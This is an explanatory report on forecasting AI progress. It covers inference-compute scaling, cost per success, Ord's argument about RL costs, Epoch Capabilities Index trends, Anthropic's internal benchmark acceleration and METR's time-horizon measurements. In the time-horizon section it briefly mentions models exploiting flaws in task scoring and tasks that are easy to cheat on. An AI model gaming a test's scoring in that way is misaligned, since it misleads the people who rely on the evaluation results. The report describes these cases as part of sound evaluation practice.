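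The tests also measured cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A $2 run that succeeds 5% of the time costs $40 per success, while a $10 run that succeeds 40% of the time costs $25. On difficult tasks, cost per success first fell as the budget grew and then rose, because the additional tokens increasingly went to runs that had already gone wrong.

Attacks with many steps show a similar trend. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Progress rose with the logarithm of inference compute, and AISI saw no plateau.

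AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, extends the measurements beyond security. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 22% by 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

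Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. For each of 289 software and security tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relation was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rule is a rough guide at best, because it implies that an hour of work needs roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a minute, while the fitted exponent implies at most 60 times as many.

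A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens a model's measured time horizon. For the best models on AISI's security tasks, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in time horizon across the past year's leading models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 3 months.

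A model that runs out of tokens wouldn't necessarily do better with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, a set of security challenges. Substantially larger budgets barely raised its score, probably because it was making no progress. Testers need the curve of score against token budget to distinguish this model from one that was about to succeed.

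### When longer reasoning lowers the score

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer on some of five tasks designed to cause such a decline. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high even with longer reasoning. These results show that the effect exists, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

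On tasks where larger models do worse, performance declined little with longer reasoning. A forecaster therefore can't use those tasks to guess where longer reasoning will hurt.

The effect was stronger in models that answer questions about sound. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model without special training did far worse when it reasoned for longer, and ordinary RL gave erratic results. Training that also rewarded good reasoning steps fixed this, and accuracy then peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The best reasoning length seems to depend on the task and the model's training, so the highest reasoning setting isn't always the most accurate.

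### Ord's cost argument

Ord argues that the gains from RL and inference take a lot of compute and that progress from adding compute will probably slow. In the o1 plots, the line for RL is half as steep as the line for inference, so matching the benefit of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more RL compute. In a later OpenAI chart, accuracy on AIME rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which is roughly consistent with this estimate.

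Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because RL was such a small part of training. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected that other leading developers might get one more tenfold increase that added little to their total compute. After that, they would have to rely mainly on using more compute for inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

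The 10,000-fold figure is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that it comes from a few dots on a chart whose compute axis has no numbers. Better methods can also make the RL curve steeper. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* includes one comparison in which the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at far smaller scale than o1 or o3.

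The price of a given score has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI reports that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about 3 in eight months, or about 5 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year across three benchmarks. The price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period.

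These two trends are compatible because a new top score costs more to reach than the last one did, but then gets cheaper. If a task costs $1,000 when a model first solves it, it should cost $100 to $200 a year later. Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the price of equally useful work may be falling more slowly.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart to compare the cost of agents with that of software engineers at $120 an hour. He divided the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the time a person would need to do it. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work at their most efficient points, but o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Ord noted that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1.

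His method probably overstates the hourly cost, because METR's chart shows the spending limit for each task, and most tasks finish below it. A few successes on very long tasks can raise a model's time horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to cover those tasks. The horizon is still much shorter than those tasks, so dividing the limit by it gives a high hourly cost even if a typical task is cheap.

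Total spending can rise because models use more compute on the same task or because they complete larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that only the first makes AI more expensive relative to the people who would otherwise do the work.

AISI's figures suggest that long tasks can still be cheap. In March 2026, its runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. With the same limit, the best models in its July results had a horizon of about 14 hours. That much human labor would cost $1,680 at Ord's rate. These are only security tasks, and the newer models may cost more per token, but their runs could cost many times more than the March runs and still be cheaper than human labor.

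Ord is right that a new top score can be very expensive at first. The results of 2026 give less support to his prediction of a slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI is 24 points above that of GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model when he wrote. But his prediction was about compute, and the ECI doesn't show how much of that gain came from compute. The prediction could still be right if most of the gain came from better methods and data.

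### Comparing models on different budgets

A score without its budget is one point on a curve. Suppose an older and a newer model have these invented scores:

| Token budget per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 55% |
| 10 million | 60% | 70% |
| 100 million | 70% | 85% |

The newer model leads by 5 points at the smallest budget and by 15 at the largest. If its developer compares a published score of 85% with an old result of 50%, the lead looks like 35 points. A tester who gave the older model 100 million tokens and the newer one 1 million would wrongly rank the older model higher.

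Even when models get equal budgets, which one does better can depend on the size of the budget. In another METR chart that Ord discusses, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets, but both newer models did better than o1 at larger ones.

Comparisons between years can overstate or understate progress. If budgets grow, part of the rise in scores comes from the extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast at a fixed cost as they did overall. The effect was much smaller for AIME and SWE-bench Verified, though they had only 19 models for SWE-bench Verified. A fixed token limit understates progress when newer models make better use of long runs, as AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens shows. AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons because, without it, the models solve too many tasks for AISI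 to calculate a time horizon.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and connects each model's results at different reasoning levels. These lines usually flatten as reasoning gets longer. The leaderboard leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, so its top score is only the best among systems below that limit.

Extending a trend in top scores into the future assumes that budgets will keep growing as they did in the data. A forecast for users with a fixed budget per task needs a trend measured at that budget.

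## Scores against calendar time

The slope of a line fitted to scores and release dates combines the effects of more training compute, better algorithms and data, and more compute spent on reasoning. The line will keep predicting scores well only if these inputs keep growing as they did before.

### The slope as a sum of inputs

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, measures capability as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A training method that gets the same result from half the compute doubles effective compute. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, then

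ECI points per year = k × (c + a + i)

Here c is the yearly growth in training compute, a is the yearly gain from algorithms and data, and i is the contribution of extra reasoning, expressed as the growth in training compute that would have the same effect. All three are base-10 logarithms, so a value of 1 means a tenfold increase per year. The constant k is the number of ECI points that a tenfold increase adds.

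Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so c is 0.62. If algorithms contribute the same amount and extra reasoning contributes nothing, effective compute grows about 18-fold a year. An ECI slope of 14 points a year then means that each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 11 points.

A term that grows faster than before makes the line steeper. A one-time gain, such as a new way of training that no later improvement builds on, moves the line up without changing its slope. The two are hard to tell apart with only a few models before and after the change.

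### How fast algorithms improve

The estimate for algorithms is much less certain than the one for compute, because AI companies keep most of their methods secret. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of efficiency gains of 10 times a year. Cotra's figures imply a range that includes this rate. She estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress through software alone would require algorithmic gains to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is true if algorithms had been supplying between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. With training compute growing 4.2 times a year, that share amounts to algorithmic gains of between 4 and 18 times a year.

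Researchers disagree about how much of this gain would remain if training compute stopped growing. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10% of the compute in a 10^20 FLOP run but makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A company that discovered the design early and measured its benefit after years of scaling up would credit the design with a gain that came partly from the extra compute.

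Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably compare algorithms that are only a few months or a year apart. Suppose a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP. The efficiency gain looks like a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, then work out how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

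On a logarithmic scale, the corrected gain is about a quarter smaller. The correction is modest because older designs that benefit from scale are already part of the 2025 algorithms, so their growing advantage doesn't count as new progress. But Davidson made up all these numbers, and the real correction could be larger if the newest methods depend heavily on scale. He asks companies to publish the measurements that would show how large it is.

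### The break in 2024

The best ECI score has risen much faster since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. In its September 2026 frontier trend, Epoch AI finds a steady rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning trend runs from GPT-4, at 126 in March 2023, to GPT-4.5, at 138 in February 2025. The reasoning trend starts with o1-mini at 137 and reaches Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026.

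A straight line through those 13 record-setting reasoning models predicts an ECI of about 166 for September 2026 and 168 for mid-November. GPT-6 Astra matched that prediction, scoring 166 in September. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about six points above the line, which reaches 174 about five months later. Some of that gap may come from the new fitting method that Epoch AI adopted that month, and one model is not enough to establish another break in the trend.

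Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.5. Both slopes are higher than the newer ones, mainly because it sorted models by date instead of by type. Its second period began before any reasoning models existed, so it included the jump in scores when they arrived. In the newer ECI values, the record rose from 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or 15.8 points a year. Starting from o1-mini instead, the rise is 13.9 points a year. Fitting a separate line to each type of model keeps the jump out of the slopes, because it appears as a gap between the lines.

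The slope before the break probably differs because the earlier analysis went back to 2022 and so included the large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while the non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4. Forecasters who use 15.5 points a year in effect assume that jumps like the one in 2024 will keep happening.

### A test on four metrics

A curve with a bend nearly always fits past data better than one without, so a steeper line after some date doesn't prove that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared curves by how well they predicted the scores of AI models left out of the fitting.

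The study used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several math benchmarks, and an index built from the WeirdML V2 machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a single straight line, and the others included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with a break at whatever date fitted best, an exponential, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

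For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. They then added one model at a time, refitting the curves each time, until they reached the end of the data. They judged the best curve to be the one with the smallest average error over the following six months. To test how robust each result was, they left out single models or blocks of data and checked whether a different curve then had the smallest error.

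The evidence for acceleration was strong on the ECI, the time horizon and the math index, where two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The result held whether the researchers used only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also tried daily values that rise gradually between releases, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

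The study provides weaker evidence about the shape of the acceleration. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted some of the metrics about as well as the two straight lines did, but they imply very different results for 2028. The study also can't separate the effects of reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets, because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

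Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, so the skills that developers have trained hardest may not help much. Progress may also have sped up without being detected, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

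The three metrics that accelerated are not fully independent, because all three depend heavily on programming or mathematics, and the ECI and the math index share some benchmarks. In these fields, a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The study is good evidence that progress accelerated there, but the rate may differ for work that is harder to grade.

### Anthropic's internal scores

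From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data from Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the benchmark scores are the main evidence outsiders can check.

AECI is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its values aren't directly comparable with public ones, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR estimated that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).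 *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the newer slope as 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15.

The data included four unreleased Anthropic models. One dates from 2022, and Anthropic finished training the others, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Model 4 scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report.

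The result depends a lot on the comparison group. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the data includes models from other labs (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also warned that Anthropic's recent pace looks more impressive because the company had improved relatively slowly before, and that its models may be overfitted to the benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so the change must be in a or i in the sum above. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and thinks other factors also mattered in late 2025. Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind this, so the scores are better evidence that progress sped up than of why it did.

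### One jump or a lasting change

The scores might also reflect a single jump. Suppose AECI usually rises by 15 points a year, and one new family of larger models adds 7 points once. The score would rise by 22 points that year, which would look like an acceleration to almost 1.5 times the usual rate, but it would rise by only 15 points the next year.

Anthropic's Mythos models are an obvious candidate for such a jump, because they belong to a larger family than Opus, previously the company's largest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no change in slope. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because they continue the steeper trend after Mythos. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newer data raised the estimate to about 1.9.

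A jump could still account for part of the increase. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterward was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised this to 1.69. Without the Mythos models, the recent slope was even steeper, at about 35 points a year. That trend can't last long unless Opus overtakes Mythos or Mythos speeds up too, so dprkay suspects that Opus was partly catching up by learning from the larger models. The error bars are wide enough to allow several of these explanations. A jump followed by a more modest acceleration seems at least as plausible as a doubling of the slope in October 2025 without a jump.

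nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still active after METR's report, suggests a different cause. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. If both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, only at different times, then Anthropic's acceleration doesn't need AI-assisted research to explain it. Each company would have sped up once, and the frontier wouldn't be moving at four times its original pace.

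Epoch AI's public scores also show Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's best ECI rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about 13 points a year. It then rose about 22 points a year through the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Over the same months, the overall frontier stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year, because OpenAI and Google had been ahead and Anthropic was catching up.

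If Anthropic was getting a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, its slope should stay about where it is or decline as that benefit runs out, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the slope should keep rising. The public data still covers too little time to distinguish the two explanations, though Fable 5.2 is above the frontier line, which shows that Anthropic has done more than catch up.

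### Whether every point is worth the same

All these slopes depend on one ECI point representing the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Temperature does, since going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. A mathematics test can show that one student is better than another, but not that the gap between them equals the gap between two other students. Without equal units, readers can't tell from a graph whether progress is accelerating or is steady but plotted on a distorted scale.

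Distances on the ECI depend on the choice of S-curve. With the curve Epoch AI uses, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Distances between time horizons depend even more on the choice of scale. If an hour were the right unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it.

Lewis considers the choice of S-curve a fairly minor problem. Ranks carry no information about the distances between models, yet a model's ECI and its rank have a correlation of about 0.97, so the broad picture doesn't depend much on the curve. He is more concerned that people design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do. If newer tests spread models out differently from older ones, a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. The ECI can separate the two only by assuming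 that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same shape. The ECI and METR's time horizon both rely on tests designed this way, so the break they share in 2024 could come from a common flaw.

This objection applies especially to the ECI trend. The non-reasoning line covers scores from 126 to 138 and the reasoning line covers 137 to 162, so the two hardly overlap. If the scale were stretched by a factor of about two above 137, steady progress would produce much the same graph. It is somewhat reassuring that Epoch AI applied the same type of S-curve to WeirdML and found no break, since this shows that the formula doesn't create an acceleration by itself.

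The best reply is to compare how long different developers took to cover the same part of the scale, which doesn't require equal units. The frontier took 239 days to go from 147 (o3, April 2025) to 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025). Anthropic took 129 days to cover the same range, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes neither duration as long as the models stay in the same order. So Anthropic moved through this range faster than the frontier had, though each score could be off by a couple of points, and following others may be easier than leading.

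This reply doesn't work for the frontier, which passes each level only once, so Lewis's objection still applies to claims about how much more capable frontier AI has become. It matters less for forecasts of test scores. If the ECI keeps rising linearly, the trend predicts when models will reach 50% on a benchmark of known difficulty, whether or not each point represents the same gain in capability.

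### If compute growth slows

Slower compute growth would flatten the trend directly by reducing c. It could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labor and compute for experiments matter about equally. New ideas also get harder to find, so labor and compute both have to keep growing to maintain the pace of discovery.

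The table below combines these assumptions with the earlier estimates and leaves out inference compute. At the start, training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, algorithms contribute as much, and the ECI rises by 14 points a year. Research labor doubles every year, which is the upper end of dprkay's guess for growth in the number of researchers, and compute for experiments grows at the same rate as training compute.

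| Yearly growth in compute | ECI points per year if algorithms keep their pace | ECI points per year if algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times | 14 | 14 |
| 2 times | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| No growth | 7 | 2.3 |

If compute growth fell from 4.2 times to 2 times a year, progress would slow by a quarter to almost a half. If algorithms had been supplying two-thirds of the growth instead of half, the rates in that row would be 11.6 and 8.3. The second column of rates is for the long run. The trend would bend gradually because developers would at first still be applying methods from earlier experiments. Gains that depend on scale would also shrink. In Davidson's example, they would shrink by about a quarter if training compute stopped growing.

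AI systems that do research could make up for some of the lost compute. In Cotra's model, making research labor ten times as productive compensates for having a tenth of the compute for experiments. In informal polls of Anthropic staff, the highest guess was that AI had sped up their work 12-fold, though METR gave those polls little weight. If compute stopped growing, a speedup of that size would replace about 1.7 years of the missing growth in compute for experiments. It would not replace the missing growth in training compute, so even if algorithms kept improving at full pace, the ECI would rise by only about 7 points a year.

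## Time horizons: measuring tasks by how long people take

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a stated chance of success. This unit makes it easier to interpret than the ECI, whose points have no meaning outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the measure and applied it to models going back to GPT-2.

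### From tasks to success rates

The researchers started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours. One is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and another is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The last seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each.

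Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, making over 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

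Each model works as an agent inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results. It attempts every task about eight times (METR has since cut this to six). A program scores each run. If the result is a number, such as the speed of a piece of code, the run counts as a success when that number reaches a threshold based on human performance. METR also looks for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and checks that the model had enough tokens.

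Some tasks are variants of each other. To keep large groups of variants from dominating, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of the size of its group. A group of nine similar tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated ones.

### From success rates to a horizon

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P = σ(b × (log2 T50 − log2 t))

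P is the probability of success, t is the time people need for the task, and T50 is the model's 50% horizon. The slope b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with log2 T50 as the model's capability and log2 t as the task's difficulty. The ECI estimates difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long people take.

Suppose a model has a T50 of 60 minutes and a b of 0.6, about average on METR's tasks. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. For a 4-hour task, which is two doublings longer, it is σ(−1.2), or 23%.

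The 80% horizon is the task length at which P = 0.8. The log odds there are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. This puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes.

The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons depends only on b. When b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and if b were 1.2, it would be nearly half. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to values of b between about 0.5 and 0.7.

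METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

In the formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30.

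The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against release date, using only frontier models. If the line rises by 1.8 doublings a year, the doubling time is 12/1.8 = 6.7 months. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years.

### What a two-hour horizon means

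METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. People often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model could also run all day and still have a ten-minute horizon if it rarely finished tasks that take people longer than that.

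The work also has to be one connected task. A thousand one-hour math problems count as separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes new problems.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants a model for one recurring job will learn more from trying it on that job than from its horizon.

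The human times come from people who know the field but not the project, such as new hires or freelancers. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

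### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler curve for the same data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Then

P = 0.5^(t/T50)

and T50 works like the half-life of a radioactive material. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

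This is the p^L formula for multi-step answers, with L measured in human minutes instead of steps. Under this model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon.

For a model with a one-hour horizon, the two curves give these success rates:

| Human time | METR's logistic curve (b = 0.6) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
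| 1 minute | 97% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The curves differ most on tasks much longer than the horizon. On an eight-hour task, the logistic curve still predicts about a one-in-seven chance of success, while a constant failure rate makes success almost impossible.

Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six models and judged that it fitted about as well overall as the logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others, but he didn't test this formally. His curve has one constant per model instead of the logistic curve's two, which counts in its favor if the fits are equally good.

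The measured 80% horizons are inconclusive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this close enough to his predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. The 4-to-6-fold gap between the two horizons across all the models METR tested is harder to reconcile with his prediction, but METR calculates both horizons from its logistic curve, so the gap depends partly on the shape of that curve.

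People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord gives 6%, which is the prediction for 6 hours, so he greatly understates the gap.

People's success rates may fall more slowly than AI models' as tasks get longer because people are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. The slower fall could also come from combining data on people of different abilities. Even if each person has a constant failure rate, the strongest people supply most of the successes on long tasks, which makes the combined curve fall more slowly. Tasks that vary in difficulty per minute could have the same effect on an AI model's curve.

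Models have also become better at recovering from mistakes. In 12 of the 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 that Kwa and colleagues examined, the model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. o1 did so in only 2 of 32 failed runs, although its failures came on harder tasks. If this continues, a constant failure rate may describe newer models less well than it describes the ones Ord studied.

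### Doubling times since the first estimate

The March 2025 paper put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, for models released from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers calculated the interval by randomly resampling the groups of tasks, the tasks and the runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The doubling time for 80% horizons was almost the same, at 204 days.

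The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found that errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

The paper also found signs of faster growth. The o3 model was well above the long-run trend line, and models from 2024 onward suggested a doubling time of between four and five months. The paper's headline figure was seven months, but some later press coverage describes the original chart as showing a four-month doubling, which was the pace of the latest few models.

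In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15, and changed the description or the human time of 53 others, mainly because some were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved to different testing software, which made little difference. The table shows the doubling times on both versions, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

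| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first column's figure of 196 days differs from the paper's 207 because METR had added models released later in 2025. The identical figure for the new version isn't an independent check, because its trend uses the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't rerun on the new tasks.

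The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, mostly because the tasks changed. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Lower values at the start of the trend line and higher ones at the end both make it steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Doubling times therefore depend partly on the tasks, and comparing those from the old and new sets can make progress appear to have accelerated when it didn't.

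The new version also raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. The added tasks narrowed the interval around the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, and its upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729.

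Within weeks, these tasks were also too easy to measure newer models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This estimate came just after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and is lower than the 14.5 hours METR first announced. In May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

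*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon estimates on November 20 with a new set of tasks, TH2. Many of the new tasks would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

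A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024, but both the tasks and the models have changed, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown. The 3.6-month doubling time also fits the older measurements fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and ten months of growth at this rate would raise that to about 37 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was the leading model on the ECI.

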